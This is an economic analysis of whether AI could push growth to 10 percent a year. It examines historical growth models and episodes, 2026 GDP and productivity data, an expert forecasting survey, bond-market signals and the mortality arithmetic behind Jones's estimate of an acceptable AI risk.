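One explanation is that growth rises with the size of the economy, because a larger economy can invest more in new ideas. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation can invest four times as much, so it adds four units of each, for a total of six, and output rises ninefold to 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration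 by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on it.

Roodman fits a version of this idea to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE:

growth rate = constant × output^B

Growth is steady if B is zero and speeds up as output rises if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. In this model, if one doubling takes 20 years, output becomes infinite about 43 years after that doubling ends.

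The model therefore reaches infinite output on a definite date. Roodman lets random shocks, such as plagues and wars, push output up or down, but they barely change this result. Starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way. He doesn't believe in infinite output and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, output collapses instead of growing to infinity.

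Recent data already fit the model badly. World output grew 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, but on the smooth curve that leads to 2047 it would have grown about 5 percent a year, and growth would pass 10 percent before 2030. When Roodman uses the model to predict each data point from earlier ones, actual output is far higher than predicted in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and lower at all four data points since 1990. A similar exercise from 1960 turned out worse. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

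### Whether growth was already accelerating before 1800

Much of the apparent pattern rests on guesses about the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traces the source of well-known population figures that the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993. The figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also found little sign of a long acceleration in archaeological data. He concludes that a one-time jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. The table above is consistent with this, since growth stays between 0.06 and 0.11 percent for 6,500 years and rises clearly only after 1500.

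The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agrees that the early data can't show whether growth accelerated gradually or in separate jumps. An error of 50 percent in the estimated population in the year 1 could change the result, and the real error may be larger. He still favors gradual acceleration because growth has clearly kept speeding up since 1500, when the data become more reliable, and because a theory of several jumps has more adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any history.

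In another reply to Garfinkel's post, Roodman points out that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth rises in exact proportion to output, which means a B of 1. Any B above zero still produces an explosion, only a slower one. But Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, which he thinks may all be over. He adds that episodes needn't imply a calm future. Robin Hanson, who first set out that view in detail, extrapolated from the few past jumps and concluded that the next one could bring an economy that doubles in days or weeks. Two or three past events are far too few for such a prediction, but the shape of early growth still matters less than it first seems, because people can accept either shape and disagree about what comes next.

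The slowdown since the 1960s is a more serious problem for the view that the old pattern will continue. World output grew about 6 percent a year in 1965 but only about 3.5 percent more recently, according to a reader's comment archived with the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*. The economy doubled three times in between, so growth should have risen a good deal under the theory that a larger economy grows faster.

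Davidson attributes the end of the long acceleration to falling birth rates. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise argue that semi-endogenous growth theory successfully explains why world growth levelled off in the mid-twentieth century, because population growth was slowing in middle- and high-income countries. The explanation is plausible, though economists arrived at it only after growth had levelled off. It also weakens the simplest argument from long-run history, because it implies that the acceleration won't resume unless AI can do what the extra people once did.

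History contains one well-measured case of growth rising fivefold in the leading economy, the same ratio as a rise from 2 percent to 10 percent. British labour productivity grew 0.2 percent a year from 1760 to 1800 and 1.1 percent a year from 1830 to 1860, according to Crafts and Woltjer. The change took about 65 years, from the midpoint of one period to the midpoint of the other. Economists used to think the change was more sudden. Older estimates had total British output growing 2.7 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. Newer estimates put it at 1.6 percent, partly because the older ones gave the fast-growing cotton industry far too much weight.

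If AI raised growth at the same proportional pace, starting now, growth would reach 10 percent around 2090. The comparison is loose, because Britain's fivefold rise added only 0.9 percentage points and AI would have to add eight. Still, Britain's rise shows that a frontier economy's growth rate can change a great deal, and that people living through the change might not notice it for decades.

### Economies that have grown about 10 percent a year

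Some economies have grown at close to 10 percent a year for decades, and others have grown much faster for a few years. The table gives rounded figures for total output from national statistics.

| Economy | Period | Growth a year | Duration | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1955–1973 | about 9% | 18 years | Catching up |
| South Korea | 1963–1996 | about 9% | 33 years | Catching up |
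| China | 1978–2010 | about 10% | 32 years | Catching up |
| United States | 1941–1943 | about 18% | 3 years | War production |
| Guyana | 2020–2023 | about 40% | 4 years | New oil fields |

Population growth contributed about one percentage point to the Japanese and Chinese rates and somewhat more to the South Korean rate, so none of the three countries averaged 10 percent growth per person. Productivity grew more slowly still. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that output per hour grew 7.1 percent a year in Japan from 1950 to 1974 and 4.9 percent a year in South Korea from 1960 to 1990. A large part of South Korea's growth came from more people working more hours, and more than half of its rise in output per hour came from extra capital.

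Catch-up growth slows as the gap closes. In Japan, growth in output per hour halved to 3.5 percent a year between 1974 and 1990. Western Europe followed a similar course. From 1950 to 1974, output per hour grew 6.7 percent a year in Italy and 5.9 percent in Spain. In the United States, which had no leading country to copy, it grew only 2.7 percent a year.

Europe's catch-up growth came only partly from copying more advanced machinery. Crafts and Woltjer cite a study of why European countries had much lower total factor productivity (TFP) than the United States in 1960. Austria's TFP, for example, was 60 percent of the American level, but the technology available to it was 94 percent as good, so most of the gap came from using that technology inefficiently. Another study found that moving workers between sectors, chiefly out of farming, added 1.4 percentage points a year to growth in Italy.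 A country can make that shift only once, and the United States has already made it.

Even with these advantages, Japan's TFP grew 4.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1974, the highest rate in Crafts and Woltjer's international comparison but far below 6.7 percent.

Catch-up growth could still be a useful guide, because it shows how fast a society can build factories and retrain workers once it knows what to build. If AI produced inventions much faster than firms could adopt them, rich countries would have a backlog of better methods to install, much as Japan did in 1950. China's experience suggests that output per person can then grow about 9 percent a year for three decades. But China was installing equipment that others had already tested, and nobody would have experience running factories designed by AI.

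American growth during the Second World War is the closest precedent for what optimists expect, because the United States was already at the technological frontier in 1941. But it still had millions of unemployed workers and much idle machinery from the Depression. The government bought huge quantities of weapons, people worked longer hours, and many women took paid jobs for the first time. None of these sources of growth could last. Growth slowed to about 8 percent in 1944, and output fell by more than a tenth in 1946 as war production ended. The episode shows that a rich country's factories and workers can expand output very quickly in an emergency, but it is weak evidence that they could do so for 20 years.

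Guyana's boom came from oil and has even less to do with technical progress. Companies began pumping offshore at the end of 2019 in a country of about 800,000 people, so a few platforms were enough to multiply GDP. Growth will slow once new fields stop opening. A large country can't repeat this, because no discovery would be big enough relative to its economy.

### What steam, electricity and computers added

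Economists usually class steam, electricity and computing as the three most important general-purpose technologies. Growth accounting measures how much each added to labour productivity by summing two gains. The gain from using the new equipment is the growth in that equipment per worker, multiplied by the share of national income it earns. The gain from making the equipment more cheaply is the productivity growth of the industry that supplies it, multiplied by that industry's weight in the economy.

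For example, the steam horsepower of Britain's stationary engines rose 5.2 percent a year per worker between 1850 and 1870, and income from the engines made up 1.2 percent of national income. The increased use of these engines therefore added 0.052 × 0.012, or about 0.06 percentage points, to annual growth. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points, and railways added 0.26. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gets a total of 0.38 points a year, the most that steam ever contributed, and this peak began about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine.

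Crafts and Woltjer bring together later estimates for all three technologies:

| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
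| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

Steam power spread slowly because the early engines were poor value. They burned a lot of coal, and in 1830 water wheels still supplied as much power as steam did. High-pressure engines used far less fuel, but textile mills couldn't run them economically until boilers improved in the 1840s. One horsepower in a Lancashire mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and didn't fall to £4 until 1910. Computer prices fell by roughly 20 percent a year between 1974 and 2004, fast enough to produce the same 80 percent fall in about seven years.

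Electricity had its largest effect on American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, as Crafts reports from work by the economic historian Paul David. Part of the delay came from the need for new factory buildings. Once each machine had its own electric motor, firms could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials. This raised productivity in the factories rather than in the electrical industry, so ordinary growth accounting misses these gains. David estimated them by comparing industries that adopted motors at different rates, and the higher figure for the 1920s in the table includes them.

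Computing has been the fastest of the three. Computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did, according to estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts uses. Yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. From 1996 to 2001, the two technologies added 1.79 points a year.

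These delays give some support to the view that AI will spread quickly, because each technology reached its peak sooner than the one before. The price of AI is also falling even faster than the price of computers did. But to raise growth from 2 percent to 10, AI would have to add eight percentage points a year, about five times what information technology added annually in its best nine years. Information technology's contribution then fell by more than half after 2004.

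A few famous inventions also don't account for all growth. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, attributes the fast American growth of the early twentieth century to a handful of great inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern chemistry. But Crafts and Woltjer cite an estimate that the industries built on them supplied 38 percent of US TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. The rest came from many smaller improvements elsewhere.

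### What steady growth implies about AI

Earlier technologies left growth near 2 percent a year, which suggests that AI will too. But steady growth doesn't show that those technologies had no effect. Jones suggests that great ideas may have kept growth from slowing. AI might then be the latest such idea, and growth would fall below 2 percent without it. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

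The computer figures fit his suggestion. Between 1996 and 2001, US labour productivity grew 2.43 percent a year, and everything other than information technology supplied only 0.64 points of that. Jones and Tonetti's finding that automation accounts for most American productivity growth since 1950 also fits. However, Crafts warns that growth accounting can't measure how fast the economy would have grown without a technology. Without computers to buy, companies would have invested in something else, and engineers would have worked on other problems. So without computers, productivity would probably have grown by more than 0.64 percent a year.

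If new technologies kept growth from slowing, the steady trend is weaker evidence against 10 percent growth than it seems. The growth rate would then depend on how quickly useful inventions arrive, and over the past 150 years they may have arrived at about the pace needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ones. A technology that sped up invention could raise growth above that trend.

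Earlier technologies helped researchers without replacing them, so the amount of research still depended on how many people could do it. Semi-endogenous growth theory therefore fits the steady growth since 1870, but it also predicts much faster growth if machines do all the research. The American record can't refute that prediction because it includes no period in which machines did so.

The weight given to the historical record should therefore depend on the kind of AI. For AI that helps people with part of their work, 150 years of evidence from similar tools makes an extra point or two of growth a year much more likely than an extra eight. For AI that could run whole research programmes and factories, the American trend provides very little evidence. The experience of Japan and China is more relevant, because even with unlimited inventions, someone would still have to build the plants and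 install the equipment.

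## What economic data, markets and forecasters say now

Current data can show whether economic growth has begun to change. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent between July and September 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that a full year at the same pace would bring, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. An economy growing at 10 percent a year would add about 2.4 percent every quarter.

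The third quarter's 4.3 percent growth doesn't establish a trend. Growth was only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*) and about 2.1 percent at the start of 2026. Over the last four quarters, the economy grew about 2.2 percent, much the same as in other recent years. Early quarterly figures are also unreliable. The bureau initially put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent and raised it by 0.9 points a month later. In *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, the economist Menzie Chinn (2026) reports an early estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

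Output per hour is a better guide to technical progress, because GDP also rises when people work more. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
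| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annual rate | 4.9% |

Productivity growth in the latest quarter was the highest since 2020, but growth over the past year was only slightly above the average since 1947. Over the year, productivity rose 5.0 percent in companies outside finance but fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

Since 2019, productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle. AI can't be responsible for all of that, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Even if it were, the speedup would be only a tenth of the eight extra points needed to raise growth from 2 percent a year to 10.

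### Building AI and using it

AI affects these figures in two ways. Companies spend on data centres, chips and software, which counts as investment straight away, and people may then produce more by using AI. Only the second effect could sustain 10 percent growth. This spending raises growth only while it is rising faster than the rest of the economy, so the boost ends when spending levels off, even at a very high level.

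Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that investment in data centres and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year. That is 2.5 percent of GDP, a larger share than the telecom boom of the late 1990s reached. Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026).

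But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys $10 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 million, but GDP doesn't change because statisticians subtract the same amount as imports.

This largely explains why estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 ranged from nearly all of it to almost none. Gizmodo reports that Furman, a Harvard economist, attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information processing equipment and software. His figure does not subtract imports. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis credited AI-related investment with 39 percent of growth in the third quarter. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the whole year.

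Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board calculate the contribution both ways in Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annual growth:

| Quarter | Total GDP growth | AI investment before imports | Subtraction for imports | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
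| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Net of imports, AI investment accounted for about a third of economic growth in early 2026. Its share was more than half in late 2025, but only because the rest of the economy barely grew, so its contribution in percentage points is more informative than its share. That contribution is a rough estimate because the national accounts have no line for AI. Soto and his co-authors have to add up broad categories, such as software and power facilities, that include plenty of spending unrelated to AI.

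Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The comparison excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, which adds to GDP because it employs American workers.

Furman later estimated how large the economy would be if the boom had never happened. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy and compared actual data centre spending with its trend from 2015 to 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, the excess had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, and about 1 point of that went on imported equipment. In the model, the excess raises GDP by only 0.3 percent. The boom has also raised share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more. Including this effect brings the total to 0.6 percent.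 The excess spending began in mid-2024, so the boom has added roughly a quarter of a point a year to growth. Furman warns that this is one model and "not the definitive truth".

Goldman Sachs now estimates that AI spending lifts US GDP by about 0.1 percentage points and expects this boost to peak around the end of 2026 and then fade, according to a Taiwanese news report, 方 (2026), *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*.

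The boom may also displace other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. The economist Dean Baker, in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), cites reports that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers.

None of these economists credits the use of AI with much growth so far. Furman thinks there are small signs of higher productivity "if you squint". Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on total productivity appears small and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

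If AI were already raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. Soto and his co-authors therefore compare information, finance and professional services with industries less exposed to AI, such as construction and hotels. Productivity grows faster in the exposed group, but the group's trend hasn't changed much, so the difference probably has causes that predate AI.

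BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* describes a study by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels that compares how industries changed after 2022, which they treat as the start of AI's wider influence. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity and less use of labour and other inputs. The results are weaker with a different starting date, and the researchers call them preliminary.

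Part of the explanation is that firms use AI lightly. Although 37 percent of American workers used generative AI tools by August 2025 (Rubinton and Patro 2026, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*), a survey of executives at US firms found that adoption was widespread but shallow (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*). The executives reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. The executives may be too optimistic, or they may notice improvements before sales and output reflect them. As Soto and his co-authors point out, gains from earlier general-purpose technologies arrived years after the investment, so the absence of such gains from AI in 2026 is only weak evidence about the 2030s.

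### What 560 people forecast

The most detailed survey of expectations comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts at companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

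The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 121 took part, about one in 40. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of famous names such as Nobel laureates. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for every difference between people who take part and people who decline.

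Respondents judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030:

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Review research literature as well as a capable doctoral student; do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days; drive taxis anywhere people can drive | 47.4% |
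| Rapid | Surpass people at most mental and physical tasks; do years of research in months or days; run robots in any home or factory | 14.0% |

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 percent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

Each person then forecast the growth of total GDP, both overall and on the assumption that a given scenario came true. These are the median answers. The last column gives the 80 percent interval for 2045–49, the range that a typical respondent thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure:

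| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid | Interval, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Growth of 10 percent lies above all four intervals, even though they are for the rapid scenario. Jones's 10 percent is also growth per person, which is slightly harder to reach than 10 percent total growth when the population is growing. The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and his co-authors use for comparison, so the economists aren't unusually pessimistic.

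When the researchers combined the economists' answers for the rapid scenario into one distribution, it showed a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent. The economists therefore put the chance of 10 percent growth below one in ten even in that scenario. Multiplying by the scenario's own 14 percent probability gives a chance of less than 1.5 percent that both happen. Their full estimate for mid-century could be higher, because AI that falls short of the rapid scenario in 2030 could easily get there by 2035. The AI experts think such growth is more likely, and their combined distribution for the late 2040s shows at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more if progress is rapid.

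The most surprising result is the economists' low growth forecast for the rapid scenario. In that scenario, machines surpass people at most mental and physical work at no greater cost, which comes close to what the growth models assume when they produce growth of 18 or 30 percent. The economists do expect upheaval, forecasting that the share of adults working or looking for work will fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with roughly half of the fall due to AI. Yet they expect the economy to grow no faster than in the boom after the Second World War. They forecast that total factor productivity will grow 2.5 percent a year, while 10 percent economic growth would need about 6.7 percent.

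Their written explanations are mostly about delay. They expect AI to spread unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did, and they mention shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary that shares the paper's title. Delay is a reasonable explanation for the 2030 forecasts. It is less clear why delay would still hold growth to 3.5 percent two decades after machines became better than people at most work, unless laws or scarce resources kept people from using them.

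### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and his co-authors found that experts' long-run growth forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ over whether such AI will arrive. The researchers could compare the two sources of disagreement because each respondent gave a probability for every scenario and a growth forecast within it.

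The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7 and 20 percent. If all economists expected it to add one point to growth, moving from 7 to 20 percent would raise the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. But at a probability of 14 percent, expecting growth of 7 percent in that scenario instead of 3.5 percent would raise the overall forecast by about half a point.

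The split is imperfect because the scenarios describe 2030, and two people who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI in 2050. The method treats their disagreement as economic, although part of it is about technology.

AI has improved a lot since the survey closed in February 2026. In a paper written mostly in June, Carollo and his co-authors cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, as an example of how AI seems to be speeding up research. Soto and his co-authors report that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. The 38.6 percent chance that economists gave to slow progress now looks too high.

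But correcting it would hardly change the growth forecasts. Even if the economists became certain of the rapid scenario, their median forecast would rise only to 3.3 percent for the late 2020s and 3.5 percent for the late 2040s. To forecast 10 percent, they would have to change their minds about how the economy responds to such AI, and mathematical proofs are poor evidence on that. The productivity data since February haven't given them much reason to do so either.

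### What interest rates imply

Unlike people who answer surveys, investors can lose a lot of money if they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin (also a co-author of the survey) and Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People who expect to be far richer in 15 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, fewer want to lend and real rates rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so low long-term real rates suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon.

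The standard formula behind the argument is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption per person

Here θ is the coefficient of risk aversion from Jones's model. If everyone became certain that growth would immediately rise from 2 to 10 percent a year, real interest rates would rise by 8 percentage points with θ = 1 and by 16 with θ = 2.

Investors who are merely unsure would raise rates much less. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for ten years and may then go to 10 percent for good. The same theory implies these increases in the real rate on a 30-year bond:

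| Probability of 10 percent growth | Rise in the rate, θ = 1 | Rise in the rate, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 100% | 5.3 points | 10.7 points |

A one-in-ten chance of 10 percent growth has little effect on bond prices because investors value a bond mainly for what it pays if growth stays slow and money is tight. Bond prices can therefore show that investors aren't confident of such growth, but not that they think it impossible.

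The rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 1 percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker reports that the usual view attributes most of the rise to AI spending, but he isn't sure he agrees, since investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. The rise is also in the nominal rate, which includes compensation for inflation, and consumer prices in October were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier.

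If AI caused the rise in real rates, expectations of future wealth may have little to do with it. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres push rates up whether or not the data centres pay off. The one-point rise is also small compared with what the formula implies. With θ at 1, certainty that 10 percent growth would begin in five years would raise the ten-year real rate by 4 points. Ten-year bond yields give no information about growth that begins in the late 2030s.

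Critics of the test doubt that bond prices contain this information. The formula assumes that savers expect to share in the growth. A worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and eliminate her job should save more, which would hold rates down even if growth were about to rise sharply. Bond investors may also have given little thought to AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reasonably reply that anyone who foresees much higher rates can profit by betting against long-term bonds. But such a bet can lose money for years before it pays, and a few convinced investors may not be able to move such a large market.

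High share prices are weak evidence of fast economic growth. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Investors evidently expect these companies to earn very large profits, but they could earn those profits in an economy growing at 3 percent, by taking business from other firms or replacing workers.

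### Gains that GDP misses

AI might be improving people's lives faster than GDP shows. GDP counts things at the price buyers pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing directly, however well it teaches a student algebra. If the student's parents then stop paying a tutor, GDP falls until they spend the money on something else.

When a firm's staff spend months reorganising their work around AI, the accounts include their wages as a cost but mostly leave out the improved organisation they have created. Statisticians can also miss improvements in software. Carollo and his co-authors note that it has become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. If the whole increase is counted as inflation, the statistics leave out the improvement in the product.

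Products that become very cheap also count for less in GDP growth. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in product quantities, weighted by each product's share of spending. If translation makes up 2 percent of spending and its quantity doubles in a year, it adds about 2 points to growth. If its price then collapses and its share falls to 0.1 percent, another doubling adds only 0.1 points.

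This is partly justified, because a low price means that one more unit is worth little to buyers. When translation is free, for example, people will translate a lot of text they hardly care about. Statisticians also capture much of the benefit as the price falls, because each fall leaves buyers with more money for other things.

Statisticians can capture this gain only if they recognise the cheaper version as the same product. Suppose a family pays a lawyer $300 to check a contract, and next year an AI does the job equally well for $3. The family spends the other $297 on furniture. If statisticians treat both checks as one service whose price has fallen, they record the same legal work plus $297 of extra furniture. If they treat the AI as a new product, they record $300 less legal work, $3 of AI and $297 more furniture, so measured real output doesn't grow, even though the family benefits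 just as much.

Such gaps could plausibly hide a percentage point of growth, and perhaps more as AI spreads, but they are unlikely to be hiding growth of 10 percent. If true growth was 10 percent while measured growth was 2 percent, GDP would have to leave out benefits worth 8 percent of GDP in the first year. At today's size of the US economy, that is about $2.7 trillion, or $10,000 for every American over 15. It would have to leave out a further $10,000 or more per person in the second year, and again in the third. Free tutoring and cheaper contracts are valuable, but it's hard to believe that the average adult gains that much from AI every year without it showing up in anyone's spending.

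The largest gap is in health, because GDP doesn't count how long people live. A cheap pill that gives a patient one more year adds a few dollars to GDP, although that year is worth about $250,000 by the figures Jones uses. If AI halved mortality, even very good growth statistics would barely show it.

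## What halving mortality would take

Halving mortality could mean halving the number of deaths each year, halving the risk of dying at every age, or doubling life expectancy. In Jones's model, halving the risk at every age doubles life expectancy, but in reality it would add only about eight years. Doubling life expectancy would require death rates roughly a thousand times lower than today's.

The number of deaths is a poor measure of progress because it depends on how many old people there are. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, count 3.09 million American deaths in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, even though the death rate fell in every age group. Statisticians therefore prefer the age-adjusted death rate, which is what the yearly death rate would be if the population's mix of ages never changed. It fell by 4.6 percent to 689 per 100,000, the lowest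 on record. (Part of that fall probably comes from new population estimates. The figures imply that the number of Americans aged 85 and over grew by 9 percent in one year, which is hard to believe.)

Medicine also can't keep the number of deaths down forever. If every death rate halved overnight, half as many people would die in the first year, but deaths would climb again as the survivors aged. In a country with a constant number of births and no migration, the yearly number of deaths would eventually return to its old level, because everyone born still dies.

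### Why half the death rate adds about eight years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. They double about every eight years. The pattern is easy to see in the 2025 figures from Ahmad and his co-authors:

| Age | Deaths per 100,000 people | Ratio to the group ten years younger |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 111 | |
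| 35–44 | 204 | 1.8 |
| 45–54 | 381 | 1.9 |
| 55–64 | 844 | 2.2 |
| 65–74 | 1,743 | 2.1 |
| 75–84 | 4,087 | 2.3 |

With a doubling time of eight years, the pattern is

death rate at age x = a × 2^(x ÷ 8)

where a is a constant. Halving the rate has the same effect as subtracting eight from the age:

½ × a × 2^(x ÷ 8) = a × 2^((x − 8) ÷ 8)

If mortality halved, a person of 70 would have the death rate that a person of 62 has now. Everyone would reach each level of risk eight years later, so life expectancy would rise by about eight years.

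The American rates in the table double a little more slowly, about every nine years between the ages of 40 and 80. But halving the actual rates at every age in a simple life table still raises life expectancy from about 79 years to about 87, if rates past 85 keep doubling every eight years. A second halving would add about eight years more, and so would each one after that:

| Death rates at every age | Life expectancy, starting from 80 |
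|---|---|
| Halved | 88 |
| Divided by 4 | 96 |
| Divided by 10 | 107 |
| Divided by 100 | 133 |
| Divided by 1,000 | 160 |

If death rates double with every eight years of age, doubling a life expectancy of 80 would require halving them ten times, a reduction by a factor of 1,024. If they double every nine years, the factor is nearly 500. If today's rates fell by a factor of 1,000, a 70-year-old's chance of dying within a year would be about 2 in 100,000, compared with 14 in 100,000 now for American children aged 5 to 14, the safest age group.

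Jones avoids this arithmetic by assuming the same death rate for everyone at every age. Halving mortality in his model lowers that rate from 1 percent a year, about what an American of 62 faces, to 0.5 percent, about what an American of 53 faces. That improvement is plausible at a single age, but people in the model keep the lower rate for the rest of their lives, so they live for 200 years on average.

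### What eight more years would justify

Jones's conclusion that a planner might accept a large risk of extinction depends mostly on doubled life expectancy. We can put a smaller gain into the same formula. Eight years on top of 80 is a rise of 10 percent, so life expectancy in his model would go from 100 years to 110, and the death rate m from 1 percent to 1 ÷ 110, or 0.91 percent. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 percent, welfare per person is

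7 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0091) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0091 + 0.10) = 358

Without AI it is 325. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325 ÷ 358, or about 9 percent, compared with 29 percent when life expectancy doubles. Jones did not make this calculation, and it is only a rough one. The middle row below is new, and the other two are from his paper:

| What AI brings | Acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 | Acceptable risk, risk aversion of 3 |
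|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth only | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 percent growth, life expectancy up 10 percent | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| 10 percent growth, life expectancy doubled | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Growth matters relatively more with the smaller gain in life expectancy. With risk aversion of 2, the extra years alone would justify a risk of 4.7 percent, about the same as growth alone would justify.

An acceptable risk of 9 percent may be too low for people who are already alive. A 40-year-old with 40 years left would gain about eight years, or 20 percent of their remaining time. If we raise life expectancy in the model by 20 percent instead of 10, the acceptable risk rises to 13 percent.

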